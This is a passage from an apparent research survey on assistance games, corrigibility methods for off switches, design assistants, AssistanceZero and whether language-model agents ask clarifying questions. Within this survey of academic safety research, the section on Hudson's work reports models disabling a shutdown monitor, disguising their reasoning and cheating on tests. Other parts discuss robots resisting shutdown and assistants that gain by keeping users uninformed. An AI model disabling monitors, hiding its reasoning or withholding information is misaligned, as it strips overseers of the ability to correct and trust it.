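They also proposed a test for missing items. The robot obeys the first few orders, ten in their simulation, without exception. For each order, it finds the preferences that best fit the order and checks whether that order would be the right choice under them. If it often wouldn't be, the robot's list is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulation, this helped robots with missing items and did no harm to the others.

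Carey found a case that this test misses. Suppose the kitchen assistant can't tell storing old cabinets from throwing them away, and records both as "remove cabinets." The homeowner always has them stored. The assistant predicts every order correctly, passes the test, and then starts throwing cabinets away. In Carey's version, the system could even fail to distinguish shutting down from another action.

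A simpler way of interpreting people may be safer when the robot's model of them is in doubt. Milli and colleagues showed that a robot using only the preferences that best fit a person's orders makes the same choices even if it misjudges how careless the person is, while the theoretically optimal robot may not. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan proved that interpreting people's actions literally is also more robust to mistakes about whether they are trying to teach the robot. The pragmatic robots that did so well with cooperative teachers are therefore riskier to use with strangers.

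### The assistant may know things the user doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the homeowner knows whether the proposed action is good. In practice, the assistant may know something the homeowner doesn't, such as what a wiring diagram shows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the assistant may then do better by not asking, even if the homeowner is perfectly rational and the two want exactly the same thing.

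In their File Deletion Game, a user wants to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The assistant has obtained code that is either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

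| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. A user with version 1.0 expects an average payoff of −1, so they refuse. A user with version 2.0 expects an average payoff of +2, so they agree. The overall expected payoff is therefore (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. The users answer as before, but the assistant no longer misses the +3 from running legacy code on version 1.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which is higher than under any other plan. A user who hears the question now knows that the code is modern.

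If the mistake were worse, the assistant would stop acting alone, but it still wouldn't ask every time. If running legacy code on version 2.0 lost more than 3, its best plan would be to discard legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, for an expected payoff of 5/4.

When the user and the assistant each have information the other lacks, telling the user more can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues proved that the more intuitive pattern, in which a better-informed user gets more say, holds at the extremes. The assistant can always defer without loss if the user has all of its information, and it never needs to defer if it has all of the user's.

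Their example has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two types of code:

| User's system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If users see only the first digit of their version, those with 1.0 or 1.1 can't tell which they have, so they refuse. Those with 2.0 agree. The assistant's best plan is always to ask, and the expected payoff is 1.

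If users see the full version number, the best plan earns 4/3, but the assistant now asks only about type B code and runs type A code without asking. Users can give the right answers about type B code by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on the others. Those answers would be wrong for type A code on versions 1.0 and 1.1, so the assistant asks only about type B to let users know which type they are judging.

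In the File Deletion Game, the assistant could solve the problem by telling the user which code it has. The user could then decide correctly in all four cases, the expected payoff would rise to 2, and the assistant could always defer. The problem returns when the assistant has more to report than it can convey. Garber and colleagues proved that allowing the assistant one more possible message can turn it from one that always waits into one that hardly ever does. The extra message makes a better plan possible, but that plan may work only if the assistant also uses its choice between waiting and acting as a signal. Reducing the number of messages the user can send, or giving the assistant less information, can also make it wait less.

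A kitchen assistant can write a report of any length, but few homeowners will read forty pages about wiring, so communication is still limited. Another risk arises when the user doesn't consider why the assistant is asking. Garber and colleagues found cases where giving such a user more information worsens the expected result, so the assistant could have a reason to keep the user less informed.

Acting alone in these games gives the user a better expected payoff by definition, but that payoff may leave out part of what people want, such as being asked before a program deletes their files. The games also have only one round and assume that feedback takes no effort, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often situations like these arise in real life.

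### Asking takes effort, and the work continues

Freedman and Gleave changed the off-switch game in three ways that make it more like ordinary work. First, they let the game run for many rounds. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one harmful and one useful. It proposes the harmful one, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot should obey if the game has only one round, but with 99 rounds left, it does better by staying on and proposing the useful action next.

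Letting the person also say "wait," meaning "don't do that, but stay on," fixes this because they can then reject one proposal without ending the work. A rational person who still orders a shutdown must think that nothing else the robot could propose is worth doing, so the robot loses nothing by obeying.

People make mistakes, particularly when they have to judge long plans. If a robot knows that a person wrongly orders a shutdown 10% of the time, it may sometimes ignore the order. It could ask about one small step at a time, which people judge more reliably, but then it must ask many more questions. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that would be very safe but almost useless, because it checks with its owner before picking up each mug, rinsing each plate and touching each sofa cushion.

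If each question lowers the payoff by 1 and the homeowner never makes a mistake, the assistant should ask about the action worth +10 or −10 only when it is less than 90% sure. At 95% it acts without asking, and over 100 such actions it will get about five wrong. It doesn't give the homeowner a chance to prevent those mistakes, although it would still stop if the homeowner told it to.

Freedman and Gleave therefore suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. In most of their examples, a robot that won't shut down still doesn't carry out the action the person rejected, but pauses, skips the round or proposes something else. Gleave would rather have an assistant that asks only when it is unsure, provided its uncertainty is calibrated. That seems right for housework, but it is less reassuring for a system with a faulty reward function, because such a system in Carey's game carries out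 the rejected action.

### Building in deference directly

Some researchers want a system to accept correction whether or not it is uncertain. Most of them start from criteria Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. Under these criteria, the system should shut down when asked, neither prevent nor cause the request, make sure that any systems it creates also obey, and otherwise do its job.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the system five separate goals in order of priority:

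1. Wait for the person's decision.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions with large or irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The system maximises a weighted sum of its scores on these goals. Let $\alpha_i$ be the weight on goal $i$, and let $B$ be the largest amount that any task can gain or lose. One of Nayebi's conditions on the weights is

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

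The system scores +1 on the first goal for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off, so waiting is worth $2\alpha_1$ more. Twice the right-hand side is the most it could gain on truthfulness, low impact and the task combined, so no task is valuable enough to justify acting without the person. In the File Deletion Game, such an assistant would always wait. It could also tell the user which code it had, because Nayebi's version of the game allows messages.

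Nayebi proves that this works exactly in a single round, regardless of what the person and the system each know, and even if the person makes mistakes. A second theorem covers many rounds and systems that create other systems. It gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation when the system has learned each goal only approximately, as long as the errors are small.

Deference alone doesn't ensure good results. To conclude that the person benefits on average, Nayebi assumes that they stop every action they should expect to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself does no harm on average. A homeowner who approves everything violates the first assumption. The assistant also waits before every action, which brings back the problem of the mugs and sofa cushions. If attackers can modify the system, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever stop deferring, though checking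 a limited number of steps is feasible.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) lets the system act without waiting but removes its reason to resist correction. Suppose a robot is crossing a grid to reach a target. One square on the direct path may trigger a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. A robot rewarded only for reaching the target will take the direct path and refuse to shut down. If its designers forbid refusal, it will detour to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it will try to trigger the request.

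Hudson's method first gives the robot a free way to refuse any request. It then scores each action by what the robot would expect to earn if it did refuse, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting:

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbf{1}[i = 1]$$

Here $a_0$ is the action combined with refusing requests, $a_1$ is the same action combined with accepting them, and $Q$ is the expected long-run reward under the original goal. Suppose the direct path is worth 10 to a robot that refuses requests, and the detour is worth 9.

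| Action | Refuse requests | Accept requests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 10 | 10 + δ |
| Detour to the button | 9 | 9 + δ |

The robot's best choice is to take the direct path and accept a shutdown request if one comes. It receives its score when it chooses an action and doesn't count later rewards separately, so it gains nothing by staying switched on to collect them.

Hudson proves that this works for almost any goal, with no loss of performance until someone requests a change. Unlike the off-switch game, it doesn't require the system to be trying to satisfy the user. The proof assumes that a system's actions have the same effects whatever its goal is, that the system doesn't value keeping its goal for its own sake, and that blocking a change request carries at least a small penalty. A system that could gain by dismantling the switch for parts, as in Carey's game, would still have a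 reason to do it.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had to write code that passed tests, which they could do only by cheating. They were told that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed a plan to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time under the ordinary goal and 1% under the transformed one. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated on about 92% of the tasks, because the method makes a system accept correction without improving its goal. Hudson notes that such a system can do a lot of damage before anyone corrects it.

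*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that people should be able to say when they can't compare two options, which means allowing their preferences to be incomplete. Standard methods for learning what people want make them choose anyway. A homeowner who has to choose between a brighter kitchen and their grandfather's cabinets might pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. The assistant would take this for carelessness and so have less reason to defer to them.

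Thornley has proposed giving the AI itself incomplete preferences. In Hudson's description, the AI compares two futures only if it runs for the same length of time in both, so it has no reason to give anything up to run longer. *The Veto Variable* acknowledges that its argument doesn't apply to such a system, because the argument assumes complete preferences. Hudson objects that Thornley's method can make the AI worse at its task. The method can also fail when the AI has a very small chance of continuing to run after a shutdown command, because the AI treats that chance as a certainty.

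Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions strict priority over the task, so that once a person tells the system to shut down, no amount of success at the task can make up for evading the instruction. They show that this meets the requirements for a system that is both useful and possible to shut down, provided the system has learned that the person's preference about shutdown depends on the instruction they give. They acknowledge that this dependence is hard to learn from preference data.

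Giving stop messages strict priority can also make the assistant too cautious. If obeying a stop message matters infinitely more than work on the kitchen, even a one-in-a-million chance of missing one outweighs all that work, and the assistant might spend the whole day checking its messages. Nayebi's finite weights let the assistant accept a small enough risk, but its designers must know in advance the most that any task could be worth.

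## Does the approach work for design and building tasks?

Design is a hard test for assistance games because the brief is incomplete and the number of possible results is enormous. The designer's aims also become clearer as drafts appear. *Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design* (De Peuter, Oulasvirta and Kaski, 2021) gives the example of planning a day trip in a foreign city. Few travellers could say in advance how many museums they would visit, or whether a third would be fine with some shopping in between. They find out by looking at possible trips. *ToMigo* (2026), a study of people generating designs with AI, similarly starts from the view that creating something changes what people intend and how well they can express it.

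With most design software, the designer states the goal first and the software then solves for it, so a badly stated goal leads to a bad design. Asking the designer to compare pairs of designs instead can take hundreds of questions. Recommendation systems need data from many users, and such data exist for city trips but not for pedestrian suspension bridges. De Peuter and colleagues also object that the assistant in an assistance game acts on its own, so the designer has to watch it closely and correct its mistakes. They would rather have the assistant make suggestions while the designer makes the changes.

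### Advice that the designer can ignore

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) turned this idea into a model. At each step the assistant suggests one change, and the designer either makes it or does something else. The assistant has to learn from these choices both the designer's reward parameters and any biases that keep the designer from choosing well. For example, a trip planner who gets attached to an early draft may refuse to consider anything more than 500 metres from the current route. If the Eiffel Tower is farther away than that, an assistant that didn't account for this bias might wrongly conclude that the planner dislikes it.

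The model assumes that the designer first thinks of a change, then compares it with the suggestion and makes a noisily rational choice between the two. Suppose β = 1 and the homeowner is about to paint the kitchen walls when the assistant suggests strip lights instead. If the lights would be worth 2 more than the paint, the homeowner switches 88% of the time, so the suggestion gains 1.76 on average. An assistant that fitted the lights without asking would gain 2. But if the lights would be worth 2 less, the homeowner switches only 12% of the time, so the suggestion loses 0.24 on average, while fitting the lights would lose 2. Acting directly is better only if the assistant is more than 88% sure that the lights are better, which is the same rule as in the off-switch game.

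De Peuter and Kaski tested the method on day trips chosen from 100 sights, with a limit of 12 hours. They did 75 runs with simulated travellers, about half of whom had the 500-metre habit. Once the traveller had made 18 choices, advice led to significantly better trips than every alternative. Some of the alternatives first learned the goal, by watching the traveller or asking for comparisons, and then planned the trip automatically. A version that could also change the trip itself did better after only 8 choices, partly because it could add distant sights that the traveller would have refused to consider. But the traveller couldn't stop it from making a bad change.

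In the other task, a shop manager decides how much of three products to make in each of 50 rounds. The manager may be too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand. Unsold stock takes up storage, and running out drives customers away.

| Who decides | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Manager alone | 123.7 |
| Assistant, handing back control when unsure | 163.1 |
| Assistant, after watching the manager for 10 rounds | 165.6 |
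| Manager with advice, or assistant directly | 175.0 |
| Manager with advice | 185.5 |
| Assistant that knows the true goal | 187.6 |

Advice produced results within about 1% of those from an assistant that knew exactly what the manager wanted, but it took up the manager's time in all 50 rounds. A manager who wanted to make only a few decisions did better by letting the assistant run the shop from the start.

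The advising assistant estimated the goal only slightly better than the other methods did, which isn't enough to explain its lead. De Peuter and Kaski attribute more of the lead to the fact that people can ignore bad advice. None of the assistants could represent the true goal exactly, so all of them made mistakes, but the advising assistant's mistakes usually had no effect on the design. People who trust the software too much might accept bad suggestions and lose this protection. The assistant can allow for this bias only if its model of the user includes it. An accurate model of someone's biases could also help an assistant exploit them.

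The simulated users behaved as the assistant's model assumed, and their goals stayed fixed. The experiments therefore leave out the changing aims that De Peuter and colleagues had given as a reason for treating design differently. *GUIDE* (2026) provides some evidence from real designers, who used a tool that generates app screens and adapts to feedback. In interviews, they generally felt that the screens fitted their intentions better as a session went on, though this may be partly because their intentions shifted to match the screens.

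### Proposals a busy person can judge

People can reject bad advice only if they can tell that it is bad. A homeowner can judge a new lamp at a glance, but a plan that moves the sink, the window and two walls may take an evening to study, and many people would say no just to avoid the work. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, added this effort to the model. The probability that a user accepts a proposal is

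$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa\,[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)]}}$$

Here $\Delta V$ is how much the user thinks the proposal would improve the design, and $d$ is how far the proposal is from the current design. The function $g$ converts that distance into effort, ρ measures how much the effort deters this user, and κ measures how decisively the user responds.

A rejection can now mean that the user dislikes the proposal or that it is too much to take in, and the assistant needs to know which. It can learn about ρ by choosing the size of its proposals carefully. The amount that one answer reveals about ρ, measured as Fisher information, is $\kappa^2 g(d)^2\, p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of acceptance. Take κ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and $g(d) = d^2$, and suppose that a change of size $d$ would improve the design by $d$:

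| Size of change | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 2% | 4.5 |

Small changes reveal little because they take hardly any effort to judge, whatever ρ is, and very large ones because almost everyone rejects them. Zhu and colleagues proved that, if effort eventually grows faster than the benefit, the user is always more likely to reject the most informative proposal than to accept it. An assistant that tries only to get its next suggestion accepted will therefore learn too slowly.

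Their planner looks two proposals ahead. For each possible first proposal, it computes how a yes or a no would change its estimate of what the user wants, and what it would propose next in each case. They tested it on a simulated task in which the user privately prefers one of four branches on a map and the assistant has five proposals to get the user to the end of that branch. When large jumps were hard to judge, the planner succeeded 51.5% of the time, compared with 21.5% for an assistant that learned about the user but looked only one step ahead. When jumps were easier to judge, the planner had no advantage.

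In a shorter test with only two proposals, the planner always used the first one to find out what the user wanted. It reached the preferred goal 81.5% of the time. A planner that looked equally far ahead but ignored what it would learn from the first answer did so 55.5% of the time. The average value to the user rose only from 4.54 to 4.73, because the wrong goal was still worth 4 and the preferred one 5.

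These tests had no human participants, and the assistant knew the exact form of the users' responses. Distance was also easy to measure by counting steps on the map. Zhu and colleagues point out that in software, the difficulty of judging a change may depend on which other parts of the program rely on it.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

*AssistanceZero* had the assistant do part of the building. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues made a game in Minecraft, where players build with blocks. The player sees a translucent blueprint of a house laid over the world, but the assistant sees only the blocks and the player's actions. The building area has 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. There are about $10^{400}$ possible goals and more than 20,000 actions, although most actions are impossible at any given moment.

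Both players receive +1 whenever either of them places or breaks a block correctly, and −1 for each mistake. If the assistant thinks a block is right with probability $p$, placing it earns $2p - 1$ on average, so the assistant needs to be more than 50% sure to expect a positive reward. Some jobs need little knowledge of the goal, such as digging out the middle of a foundation once the player has dug the outline, but decorations need much more specific information.

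Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that tries out actions and makes the ones that lead to higher reward more likely. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint. When it couldn't, the assistant it trained built none of the house, and the simulated player took 203 actions, compared with 200 when working alone.

They think PPO failed because it had to learn to predict the house and act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy signal. The signal was noisy because the reward depended partly on what the player did, and because a sensible guess by the assistant could turn out wrong and be punished. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing and breaking blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

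Several changes to PPO, including an extra training signal for placing the right blocks, raised the share of the house that the assistant built to only 7.2%. One change rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might learn to keep the player from working so that it could do the work itself.

### Separating the prediction from the plan

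AssistanceZero, the algorithm that they developed instead, learns to predict the house and then plans with the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero knows the rules, so it can work out what each move leads to and who has won. An assistant can't do this, because the next state depends on what the player does and the reward depends on a house it can't see. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network that remembers the game so far and has four outputs:

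- The policy output suggests which actions are promising.
- The value output estimates the total reward still to come.
- The goal output gives the probability of each kind of block at each position in the finished house.
- The human-action output predicts what the player will do next.

The goal output gives ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions, or 11,000 numbers, which is more manageable than a probability for each of $10^{400}$ houses. These numbers are enough to estimate the reward because the game scores each block separately. They would be less suitable for a homeowner who wanted two windows to match but didn't mind which style they were.

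The assistant uses these outputs in a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures from the current state. Each simulation goes as follows:

1. The search picks an assistant action that looks good or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a player action from the human-action output and works out the resulting state.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the houses that the goal output considers possible.
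4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a new situation, uses the value output to estimate the rest, and updates its estimates for all the actions that led there.

In the first step, it chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(h, a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h, b)}}{1 + N(h, a)}$$

where $h$ is the history of the game, $Q$ is the average result of the action in earlier simulations, π is the policy output and $N$ counts how often the search has tried each action. The constant $c$ controls how much it explores.

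After each batch of games, training moves the network's policy output towards the choices the search made, and its other three outputs towards the actual rewards, blueprints and player actions. The search mattered mainly for training, since the assistant did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched the search off afterwards and let the policy output choose directly. A version without memory built nothing useful.

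### Learning how people build

The assistant practised with a simulated player, so the researchers needed a realistic one. They recorded 18 episodes of five people building houses. In half of the episodes the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player acted as the assistant. They then compared several ways of modelling the builder. In the table, a lower prediction error means the model better predicted the actions of people building alone.

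| Model of the builder | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising builders were much too fast and predicted people's behaviour poorly. The imitator predicted individual actions well, but its small errors added up and it fell far behind. The best model, based on a method called piKL, used tree search to look for good actions while staying close to what the imitator would do.

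Because of these differences, assistants trained with reward-maximising builders did worst when they worked with other simulated builders. Such a builder, when trained with PPO, approximates the noisily rational model that much of the theory relies on, so this result is a reason to check how real people behave before applying that theory to them.

### Results with simulated and real players

With the imitating builder, AssistanceZero built about 27% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158. Together they finished 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the builder alone. The assistant that the researchers later tested with people had trained with the more realistic builder. With that builder, it did 26% of the building and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179.

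They also trained two assistants in ways that resemble the early stages of training a language model. One learned to predict builders' actions from 10,000 simulated episodes, much as code-completion tools learn from existing programs. The other started from that model and was then trained further (fine-tuned) to imitate the human assistant in the recordings. Each built less than 3% of the house.

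In the human study, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone and once each with the fine-tuned imitator, AssistanceZero and a human expert, in an order that varied between participants. They didn't know which assistant they were working with. They rated the assistants' helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the imitator 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

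Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it had built the walls one block too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest, though nobody had programmed it to do so. Breaking a block that the assistant has just placed is strong evidence about the blueprint, and the goal output had learned what such evidence usually means for the neighbouring blocks.

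The assistant could learn only from actions, because the game gave it no way to ask a question in words. This is a serious handicap in building tasks. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations between people building together in Minecraft and found that builders' questions were mostly about the aim of the task, such as whether to repeat a pattern on the other side. One short answer to such a question could settle where dozens of blocks go. Some later benchmarks also rule out questions. The instructions in *MineCEraft* (2026), which tests language models as construction engineers, tell the model not to ask about dimensions, location or anything else.

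The players also had complete goals before they started, since the blueprint showed them every block. The study therefore shows that an assistant can discover a detailed goal someone already has, but it doesn't test whether an assistant can help a person who is still working out what they want.

The researchers didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which would have required people to judge single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. The imitator may also have been a weak comparison, because it learned from only about nine recorded episodes of a human assistant. The study is good evidence that planning under uncertainty can produce a useful assistant, but weaker evidence that this approach is better than the methods developers use for language models.

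### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues outlined how to train a language model in the same way. The moves would be chat messages, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, perhaps after training on real conversations, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Scoring the assistant on the whole conversation would encourage it to ask questions when the request was unclear. It would also gain less by fooling the user, since the judge would have the description of the real goal. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some hidden from the user, which would encourage the assistant to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed.

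Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used a method close to this one. They trained small language models in conversations of up to five exchanges with a simulated user who had a hidden aim that the judges could see. They varied only the simulated user, then tested the trained assistants with 283 people. When the simulator was an ordinary language model told to play a user, people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the simulator had first learned from real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time.

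On a separate benchmark, a larger simulator trained on real messages made a better practice partner than a smaller one, but a larger role-playing model brought no improvement. Training on real messages helped most with creative writing, role play and editing, and made no clear difference for maths and coding. This fits the Minecraft results, where assistants also did better after practising with a realistic builder. However, people's preference for an assistant is only indirect evidence that it had worked out their goals.

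Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also treated a conversation as an assistance game, but their assistant estimates the value of a question during the conversation and needs no extra training. They tested it on simulated cooking tasks in which the user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. It satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Part of its success came from having examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, it did about as well as an assistant that always asked, but with one-eleventh of the questions. It had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, so it couldn't make the pie crust first and ask about the filling later.

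Design tasks for language models often use a target design that the assistant can't see. *SWEET-RL* (2025) introduced web-design tasks in which a simulated user has the finished design and answers the assistant's questions about it. The paper acknowledges that a real collaborator may have only a general idea of the result, but a fixed design makes scoring more reliable.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify Before You Draw*, built a system for computer-aided design (CAD) that checks a description of a part for missing or conflicting dimensions. If it finds any, it asks about all of them in one message, and a second model then writes the program that draws the part. The system's average error in the shape was 79.9% lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 0.9% of its results were invalid, compared with 4.8% for Claude. The improvement wasn't due to the questions alone, because the drawing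 model had been trained specifically on this kind of part.

The researchers created the unclear descriptions by altering complete ones and assumed that users could answer any clear question correctly. The assumption is reasonable for someone who forgot to mention the radius of a hole, but less so for a traveller who doesn't yet know how many museums they want to visit.

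## Do current language models ask when they should?

The assistants in the previous section had special training or planning methods that gave them a reason to ask clarifying questions. Most people instead use a general-purpose language model, increasingly as an agent that works through long tasks with software tools. In 2026, several research groups gave such models incomplete requests and recorded whether they asked, what they asked and how much the answers helped.

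An agent that fails an underspecified task may have misunderstood it or may be unable to do it. Ambig-SWE, a benchmark of underspecified software-engineering tasks, scores the finished work, so it is hard to tell which happened. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) therefore designed a test in which the assistant only has to identify the task, not carry it out.

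### Identifying what a vague user wants

In a test published by a Stanford group in July 2026, a language model plays a user who opens with a request like "I need something to keep him busy." The right answer in this example is a toy excavator for children over three. The assistant can talk to the user for up to 15 turns and ends the conversation when it is ready to go ahead. After each turn, the researchers ask it in a separate thread to rank 15 candidates, including the right one.

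For shopping, the 14 wrong candidates are real products from the same Amazon search. For office and command-line work, a language model wrote 14 variants of a real task by changing details such as the dataset or the size of a deposit. The simulated user can answer only from its current idea of what it wants, much like the essay writer in *DiscoverLLM*. Another model moves that idea towards the target when something relevant comes up in the conversation, so the assistant makes progress by mentioning concrete possibilities.

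Dai and colleagues tested 14 models: three sizes of GPT-5.4, five sizes of Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5.1. The table shows how often, on average, a model ranked the right candidate first when it ended the conversation. Guessing would succeed 7% of the time.

| Opening request | Shopping | Office work | Command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
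| Abstract | 22% | 28% | 32% |
| Moderate | 24% | 39% | 42% |
| Concrete | 28% | 88% | 78% |

For office and command-line work, the models usually recognised the task if the opening message gave enough detail. When it didn't, they rarely got the missing detail from the user. Shopping stayed difficult because even the "concrete" requests were loose. The request for the toy excavator describes a small child who loves construction vehicles and gets bored with quiet toys, which fits many products. The shopping score is also strict, since a similar toy digger counts as a complete failure even though a buyer might be just as happy with it.

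The assistant had instructions to keep asking short questions until it was confident. But when a conversation began with an abstract request, GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions usually ended it within one to three turns. Claude and Gemini models took about four to six turns, and the smallest Qwen model took six to nine. Longer conversations weren't enough by themselves, since that Qwen model identified only 16% of the products.

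Early commitment may depend on the set-up as well as the model. Dai and colleagues also had 75 people play the user, each describing something they had bought on Amazon. GPT-5.4 talked to these people for about 12 turns on average and identified the right product half the time.

### Confident mistakes and honest doubt

An assistant that stops too early may fail to detect that it lacks information, or it may detect this and go ahead anyway. To distinguish these cases, Dai and colleagues labelled the candidates with letters, asked the model to pick one, and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. They counted the model as confident if the entropy of these probabilities was below the median across all conversations. They could do this for only five of the models. Combining confidence with whether the model's first choice was right gives four outcomes, shown here for abstract requests.

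| Outcome | First choice | GPT-5.4, shopping | Largest Qwen3.5, shopping | GPT-5.4, command line | Largest Qwen3.5, command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently correct | Right | 11% | 21% | 9% | 27% |
| Lucky correct | Right | 2% | 5% | 15% | 12% |
| Confidently wrong | Wrong | 43% | 43% | 31% | 18% |
| Honestly uncertain | Wrong | 44% | 31% | 45% | 43% |

Confident mistakes are the hardest to prevent, because an assistant that detects no uncertainty has no reason to ask. The label "honestly uncertain" is too generous for the last outcome, since the assistant still ended the conversation and committed to a choice, usually with many turns left to ask. The dividing line is a median, so "confident" means only that the model was surer than usual in this experiment, which could be well short of certain.

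On average, GPT-5.4 was no less uncertain about shopping requests at the end of the conversation than at the start. The Qwen models became less uncertain, mostly because they had longer conversations. Dai and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on the shopping task. After training, it was uncertain in many of the cases where it had previously been confident and wrong.

### Are people better at this?

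Dai and colleagues had 50 people take the assistant's place. The participants identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model, GLM-5.1, and about 25% for the median model. These figures are for concrete shopping requests and only five products, so the 48% isn't comparable with the 22% that models scored on abstract requests.

The standard errors are about 7 percentage points for people and 6 for GLM-5.1, so people's lead over the best model could be due to chance. Their lead over the typical model is more convincing. But people did worse than all 14 models on another score, which gives partial credit for ranking the right product near the top and deducts a little for each turn. People may have taken less care ordering the products they had rejected.

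A further comparison suggests that the models were worse at conducting a good conversation than at drawing the right conclusion from one. When they read conversations that people had conducted and ranked the products themselves, their median success rose from 25% to 49.5%.

All these percentages depend on how the simulated user behaves. When Dai and colleagues removed the gradual change in the simulated user's idea of what they wanted, all three assistants they retested scored substantially higher. Their check against real users supports the simulator: pooled success was 41% for real users and 42% for simulated ones. However, the real users already knew what they had bought, so the check provides little evidence about people who begin with only a vague wish, which is where the models did worst.

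### How often models ask about a missing detail

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a study released in February by the AI data company Scale AI, started with complete tasks and removed information from them. They did this in three steps:

1. A language model splits a request into pieces of information and labels each as part of the goal, a constraint, an input or background context. It also estimates how much damage a wrong guess would do and how easily an agent could guess correctly.
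2. It deletes one or two important pieces. For example, a request to calculate employees' total earnings from two files and put them in a spreadsheet loses the instruction to calculate anything.
3. Agents attempt the shortened task several times. The gap is critical if they always fail, divergent if their results vary, and benign if they always succeed.

A final check removed requests that had become different but valid tasks. This left 285 incomplete tasks, of which 121 had critical gaps, 94 had divergent gaps and 70 had benign gaps. The tasks came from MCP-Atlas (short jobs using software tools), TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated company) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repair).

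Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for putting questions to a simulated user who knew the deleted details. The table shows the share of attempts in which each model used the tool.

| Model | Software tools | Office work | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

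An ideal agent wouldn't reach 100%, because it could fill the benign gaps itself. But the models differ far too much for all of them to be asking at the right times.

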